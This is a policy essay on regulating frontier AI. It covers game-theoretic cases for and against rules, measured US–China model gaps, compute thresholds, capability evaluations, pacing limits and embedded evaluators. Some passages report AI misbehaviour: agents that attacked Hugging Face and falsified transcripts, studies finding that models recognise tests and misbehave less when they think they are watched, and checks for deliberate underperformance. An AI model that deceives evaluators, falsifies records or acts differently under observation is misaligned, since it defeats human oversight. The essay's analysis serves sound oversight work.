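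A numerical example using the simplest version of their model shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, which the market already exceeds. The builder can then add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The builder's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product's safety level drops from 1 to 0.9.

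A stronger rule that covers both companies can reverse this. If the builder must supply a safety level of 1 and the specialist must raise it to 2, each company earns 1, which is more than either earned without regulation. Neither would have invested that much without a rule committing them both, because each bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue. A company could therefore sincerely ask for such a rule and profit from it without harming the public.

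These results assume that customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the risks fall on third parties. The results still weaken the case for a common compromise, regulating only the uses of AI and not the general-purpose models. Laufer and colleagues give a government reason to delay a weak rule aimed at the wrong company, but not to prefer no rule to a well-placed one.

### Which beliefs would justify delay

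A government could rationally refuse to limit the pace of AI if it thought a catastrophe improbable, or not much worse than losing to a rival. Even if it greatly feared a catastrophe, it could rationally refuse if it was in a trust game and expected the rival to race. It could rationally postpone a burdensome rule if it was about to learn a lot and irreversible harm was unlikely in the meantime. Postponing light rules that produce information is much harder to justify, unless officials expect even those to be badly designed.

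A government's behavior alone may not reveal what it believes. In the two-state illustration, an official who puts the risk from each racer at 15% and the loss from a catastrophe at 1 will race. So will one who puts the risk at 1% and the loss at 20. Bessent's argument that China won't pause is similarly ambiguous, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. To tell the two games apart, one would have to know what Washington would do if it could verify that China had paused.

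Speaking of what "a government" believes is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues note that a US administration plays a second game at home, where it has to win an election every four years, and that its short-term choices there may conflict with the country's long-term interest. A delay that no model of rational states can explain might still make sense for the legislators voting on the bill.

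## The national-security argument against measurements

The formal models treat the size of a country's lead and the cost of a rule as inputs. Several organizations have now measured the lead. Good estimates of how much time a rule would cost are much scarcer, although the security argument for delay needs both. It rests on four premises:

1. A rival state is competing for the same capability.
2. Rules at home would slow the country's own companies.
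3. The slowdown would cost the country its lead.
4. Losing the lead would endanger the country.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its strongest form in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him often in describing what it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, recursive self-improvement will soon make progress compound, so the leader will pull further ahead and build weapons and missile defenses that no rival can match. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons. He wanted the US to use such a lead to offer China a share of the technology's benefits in return for accepting limits on its spread.

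This version depends on more assumptions than the one officials usually give, because AI research must speed up abruptly and the winner must keep control of what it has built. But it explains why a delay of a few weeks could matter. A month's delay would lose only about a month of progress if AI advances steadily and rivals keep copying each other, but it could determine who wins if Aschenbrenner is right.

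### Whether China is in the same race

Washington mostly takes the rivalry for granted. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, starts from a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, counters in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race narrative began largely as a Western fiction. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he still calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

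*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, gives a history that supports him. It traces the idea of restricting computing power to Western researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI. Around 2022, US officials and think tanks narrowed that concern to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first sweeping export controls on AI chips. The essay notes that China's leading AI companies are civilian, and argues that talk of an arms race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

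A belief that started in Washington can still be true, so what Chinese developers do is more useful evidence than where the belief began. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes companies that prioritize efficiency and flexible deployment. DW describes a strategy of "good enough" open models, which are now used across Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. Neither approach looks much like a race to superintelligence. But chip controls would push Chinese companies toward efficiency whatever their ambitions, so efficient models are only weak evidence that those ambitions are modest.

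Some evidence also suggests larger ambitions. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite its chief executive's statement that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human tasks) is now its main objective. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. A model that large suggests that Moonshot wants more than a good-enough model. But executives who need investors have reasons to talk about superintelligence, and the Chinese state may not share these companies' goals.

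People who accept the security argument can reply that countries can be rivals without sharing a goal. A model built to write software can also find flaws in another country's power grid, and a state that spreads ordinary AI through its factories may gain more than one that builds a brilliant model but makes little use of it. I think this reply does show that the rivalry is real.

If China competes mainly through adoption, the US gives up less by slowing frontier development, which weakens the case for delaying regulation. The two governments may also share some fears. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both had expressed concern about AI's dangers.

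### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between US and Chinese models, when given in months, is roughly the age of the US model that a new Chinese model matches. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on it in November 2025, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored almost seven months earlier. Epoch finds that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures are imprecise because the scores are uncertain. The uncertainty range is 142.8 to 147.0 for K2 Thinking and 144.5 to 148.8 for o3, so the two models may be equally capable or several months of progress apart.

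In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's scale assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

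DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On three mathematics competitions, V4 averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98%, so close to the maximum that these tests could show little difference between the models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. Both are difficult with a private test, and CAISI chose its set of tests before it had the results.

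The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI likely has a political agenda, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But an official with such an agenda might want either a large gap, to show that chip controls work, or a small one, to create urgency. Epoch has no such agenda, and its average gap of seven months is close to CAISI's eight.

Later estimates of the gap are mostly smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched a US model six months older in overall performance and one four months older in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported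 the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
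| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Chinese open-weight and US models, September 2026 | 4 months |

America's AI lead probably survived the release of Kimi K3, though not in everything. A day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, when Fable 5 replaced it. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 also beat Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, far behind the leaders. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American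 government testers found it well below the newest US models at cyberattack tasks. Mowshowitz argues that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that a preliminary, unofficial score puts it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line in Epoch's index.

Percentage gaps are much harder to interpret because they depend on the scale. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives Stanford's AI Index figure of 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% in May and 6% in June, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October. On CAISI's scale, V4's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 20%.

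All these gaps are between models that outsiders can test. A company that uses its best model internally for three months before selling it is three months further ahead than its release dates indicate, and Chinese companies can hold models back too. Unreleased models matter most for the dominance doctrine because it is about AI that speeds up a company's own research. A government therefore has a security reason to require embedded evaluators, who could tell it how far ahead its companies really are.

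### What keeps the gap where it is

Computing power should give the US a large advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If that spending produces a lead of only several months, followers must be gaining some capability without comparable spending, whether from published research, talented staff or the leaders' own models.

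Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Egypt Independent reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government has information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. Moonshot denies it. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records that China's Ministry of Commerce also rejects the accusation and argues that companies in both countries commonly use distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at cyberattacks. One possible reason is that US companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves less for a rival to copy. K3's weakness is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove it.

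In Gan's model, a follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does, so how much Chinese companies copy matters for policy. If Moonshot could do nearly as well without copying, the US would lose more of its lead by slowing down. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

Theft could close the gap much faster. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would have the model at once. A company that saved a month by skipping a safety test could still lose its whole lead through poor security.

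### What testing and reporting would cost

Reporting duties take very little time, only an occasional email in Winter and Bullock's example. Evidence on how long testing takes comes mostly from companies that chose to do it. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Testing required by law could take longer, especially if an understaffed agency kept companies waiting, and no company has yet been subject to a US law of the kind Amodei proposes.

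As a rough calculation, suppose a US company produces a major model every 26 weeks and mandatory testing adds two weeks each time, during which all work on the next model stops. The company then advances about 7% more slowly and loses a little under a month each year. If its rival keeps the same pace as before, a seven-month lead lasts about eight years and a four-month lead almost five. In practice, engineers would carry on with the next model during testing, so the loss would be smaller.

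If testing takes nine weeks and again stops all other work, the company loses about three months a year. A seven-month lead then lasts a little over two years, and a four-month lead about 16 months. The security argument therefore has some force against slow testing, and a government that takes it seriously should set deadlines for its testers and hire enough of them. Cost is a smaller problem at the frontier, because a company that spends ten times as much on computing as its Chinese rivals can afford auditors.

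An agency that can block a model could delay a company far longer than the average suggests, because it might hold the model back for months after a failed test. But a failed test means the agency found something dangerous, and then it is much less clear that releasing the model would have made the country safer.

Pauses and limits on pace are different because they are meant to cause delay. If the US alone paused for six months and its rival progressed as fast as the US had, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month and a four-month lead would disappear. Diffusion would soften this effect, but the objection would still hold. The measured gap is a good reason to hesitate over a long pause that binds only one country, but it is a poor reason to refuse incident reports or a two-week test.

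Aschenbrenner could object that this arithmetic gives every week equal value. If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, two weeks lost at that point might matter more than two months lost earlier. That would be a reason to have the testers ready and the rules settled before the acceleration begins.

### A security rule that binds: access to chips

Security concerns also lead governments to regulate. Chinese companies got around older US chip controls by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this loophole. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

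Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that the new rule and efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from the government and the US companies.

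If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the time between releases would put the company about six months further behind every year. That is several times what the US company in the calculation above loses to a two-week test. On these figures, the US could require testing at home and still extend its lead. But the forecast depends on a complete loss of access, and the rule is only weeks old. Moonshot might find other chips or improve its models more with each release.

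The chip rule is evidence about the government's motives. Chip controls cost US companies sales, and The Cairo Review puts the global chip industry's losses from the controls at hundreds of billions of dollars by mid-2025. A government that only wanted to protect its technology industry would be unlikely to accept that. Rivalry explains the rule much better, since the rule slows the rival without restricting US AI developers. It also shows that officials can write binding rules for a fast-changing technology when they want to, although chips are easier to define and count than dangerous capabilities.

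The essay objects to the controls partly because, it argues, they have blocked cooperation with China on AI safety and provoked Beijing into restricting exports of critical minerals. If so, a policy that gives the US more time may also make it harder to agree with China on how to use that time.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the security argument fails even when judged by national security. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that an extra month of speed is always worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this view, which are that the lead will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country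 safer overall.

Abiri disputes the claim that the US lead will last, citing a fall in the gap between US and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but the estimates in months also point to a short lead. Abiri's argument about innovation relies largely on research into environmental rules, including a review which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is weaker evidence about AI. Car makers have years to adapt to an emissions standard, and foreign cars sold in the same market have to meet it too, whereas a US rule on training would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

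Believers in the dominance doctrine answer that the past is a bad guide, because a short lead becomes a lasting one once AI automates AI research. Amodei made this argument in early 2025, writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic had earlier predicted, in an investor pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. As of late 2026, Chinese companies have not caught up, but public estimates show little sign that they are falling further behind. The prediction was about later models, so it may yet come true.

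Another difficulty for Abiri is that if capabilities spread within months, US safeguards protect people for only months, because a foreign developer will soon release a similar model without them. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of a US model released four months earlier. But four months is long enough to be useful if a law requires companies to test for such abilities and warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, who could then start repairs before the open model arrives.

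### When the leading model is the danger

The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds the winning system can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the doctrine and the view that superintelligence would probably destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt the assumption. A country that was first to build a system it couldn't control would gain no military advantage and would endanger itself.

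Models that do obey their users can also be a threat. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, and The Decoder reports that K3 also helped with such work without objecting. Even if their developers had trained them to refuse, people who run open-weight models themselves could remove the safeguards. US rules can't prevent this directly, but they can require US companies to guard their weights, limit distillation and find dangerous abilities early. Someone who believes that a few months' lead could decide the future should want those rules more than most people do.

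A lead can also provoke the rival. The Cairo Review warns that if either government believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack the data centers involved, and that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. On this account, the danger depends partly on what each side believes about the gap, which may differ considerably from what CAISI or Epoch would measure.

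No benchmark measures how much military power a lead of a given number of months provides. In CAISI's tests of how far models get in building attacks on browser software, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, but nobody has shown how much that difference would matter in a conflict. Past gaps also can't be used to predict whether the lead will suddenly widen when AI does most AI research. An official who refuses even a two-week test because of China is relying on a belief about how AI research will accelerate at that point. Amodei also expects this acceleration, and it is his main reason for asking governments to slow it down.

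## Technical tests: can rules for general-purpose models work?

Security rivalry gives a government little reason not to require incident reports or a two-week test, but the government might still hold back because it doesn't know how to write such rules well. A government regulating general-purpose models has to decide which models the rule covers, measure how dangerous they are, set a limit, check that companies keep to it, and revise the rule when the technology changes. A limit on the pace of AI research requires all of these steps, while a reporting duty requires little more than deciding who must report.

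### Which models a rule covers

The EU and California both rely on a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. This is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate the number before training starts. More computation also costs more, so small firms mostly stay below the threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would need roughly seven million hours, or about $14 million, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million.

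| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Work to improve the model before release, including pretraining, generating training data and fine-tuning | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Company size | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
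| Models below the threshold | The European Commission can designate them | Outside the law |
| Who can move the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, advised each year by a state department |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), provided a test case for both laws on 4 December. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. California also counts that stage, so these models fall below its threshold.

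Anthropic remains subject to SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's wording doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the law's main duties, such as publishing a report at release and notifying the state of critical incidents, apply model by model. Anthropic could therefore release a model below the threshold that advanced the frontier without having to publish a report on it.

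The EU's threshold covers any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ but didn't say how much less, so a few might fall below the EU threshold too. The Commission could still designate those models if it judged them equally capable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the attack on Hugging Face fell outside regulation because the rules rely on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers to evade controls.

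Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared the companies to pace themselves, objects that the threshold would be 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations leading models use and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

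Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks gave the 10²⁷ figure, undermines that part of Sacks's case, because a threshold near 10²⁷ would miss most of the year's Claude models. Sacks's worry about startups is more reasonable, because many can afford a $14 million training run and more will as chips get cheaper. Applying the rules only to companies above a minimum size would address that worry.

### Why computation is becoming a worse guide

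Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. If they cut it to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, or in about 15 months if they cut it to a sixth. California's legislators had some reason to expect frontier models to exceed 10²⁶ operations anyway. In March 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future ones would be "much bigger" (recorded in Willison 2025). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were still below the threshold.

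Distillation also weakens the measure, because a small model can learn abilities from a larger one that took far more computation to train. The EU's count includes the computation that generates training data, but neither law mentions the computation used to train the larger model.

Both laws also leave out the computation a model uses while it runs. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and software can check which attempts succeed. Fifty independent attempts then have a 92% chance of producing at least one working attack, although the amount of computation used in training hasn't changed.

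A capability threshold avoids these problems but is circular, because someone has to test a model to know whether it has crossed the threshold. Revenue and research spending, by contrast, are already in a company's accounts. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating companies instead of individual models, with research spending as a possible trigger. A spending trigger would miss a small, unusually efficient laboratory, and it wouldn't identify which of a company's models is dangerous. But a law that applied to every advanced model from companies above a set level of spending would have covered all the Claude models that Kaplan described. The weakness of compute thresholds is therefore a reason to choose a different trigger rather than to have no law.

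### Measuring what a model can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

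The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. At the current growth rate, that factor equals a little over four months of progress, so a legal limit based on time horizons could take effect that much too early or too late.

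Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks an AI model can complete can also reflect different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. A model therefore improves much less when it advances from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than when it advances from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

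Tests become too easy as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks will have to be ten times as long a year later. The same exercise would then cost over $10 million, and each attempt would take a specialist about two months.

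Work that requires judgment is even harder to score. For example, no automatic checker could establish whether a new AI evaluation is useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful.

A regulator could use these measurements to rank models and notice sudden acceleration, but they are too imprecise for a law that sets an exact limit. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

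### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a car, may perform better when it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

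Models also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to stop breaking rules covertly, and its rate of doing so fell from 13% to 0.4% across more than 180 test environments. They then edited the models' written reasoning, and found that models misbehaved less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

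Evaluators can partly compensate if they see more than the finished model. In *METR's Progress Report June-August 2025*, AI review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped evaluators conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. They also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about how far they could trust the results. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of some transcripts, so evaluators need to check even a complete record.

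Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. Building a working cyberattack during a test proves that a model can do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have performed below its ability. This favors rules that impose further duties when a test finds a dangerous capability, and counts against a license that treats a good result as proof of safety.

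### From a test result to harm

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct way to measure danger. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model and some without, and compare their success. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, plans to acquire biological weapons scored 25% on average when people had only the internet and 63% when they had Claude Opus 4.

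Success on written tests may not carry over to a laboratory. The research organization Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Active Site reports in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few participants succeeded that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the models. It also tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released better ones by the time the results were published in February 2026.

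Test results can overstate practical ability in software too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with companies' internal data. The benchmark-based time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. This gap matters more for forecasts of AI research than for judgments of danger, because an attacker doesn't need the reliability that a company does and can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

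### Setting a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior to an agreed standard. Kaplan answered that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, takes from it show the main one:

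| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Companies can also change a model's loss by changing how they train it or how they format the test. Anthropic proposes combining measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

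A limit on the rate of progress needs even better measurement than a fixed ceiling, which needs only an agreed test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Without them, a regulator can tell that one model is more capable than another, but not whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's, so a limit such as "half as fast as last year" has no settled meaning.

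Regulators could try to limit the risk itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider this the ideal system and give the example of capping existential risk at 1% per month. That would permit a risk of about 11% over a year, far more than most people would accept. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough to enforce the cap, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective assessments would leave room for incompetence or abuse.

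Evaluators with thorough access can still disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

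### A speed limit on AI-driven research

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. This is far longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

An inspector could tell from a company's logs when a model finished training. It is harder to tell what employees use the model for, because the same engineer may ask it to fix a billing page and then code for training models. A ban on all internal use during the waiting period would be much easier to check, but it would also stop safety researchers from using the model.

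A regulator would need to know how much AI contributes to the research to tell whether the limit was working. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside auditor would want to repeat it with other judges.

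Rules could instead limit computing power, which is easier to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job, with its owner, the chips it used and the hours it took. The company would publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would check it. In their illustration, research into new capabilities falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. They argue that companies could game the basic version, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 20% cap could secretly use 26% for this research, which is almost a third more than allowed but still far below the original 66%.

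Rules that limit capabilities research must also define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that a law could avoid disputes over the definition by counting everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work, and would count most doubtful cases as capabilities research. Tax and environmental law often treat doubtful cases the same way, though this is unfair to some people whose activity is harmless.

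Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice and warns that hurried policymakers will adopt a flawed version. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already impose a crude form of pacing with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Both views can be right, because a government could stop capability research quickly in an emergency, but a finely adjusted limit would rely on auditing methods that exist mainly as proposals from the past few months.

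### What outsiders can verify now

Embedded evaluators have begun this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access to the company, which is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who have company equipment and office space.

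METR soon published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, tentatively finding a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a government inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality.

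Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good objections to relying on voluntary evaluators. A statute could address most of them by guaranteeing access and applying the independence rules that already govern financial auditors.

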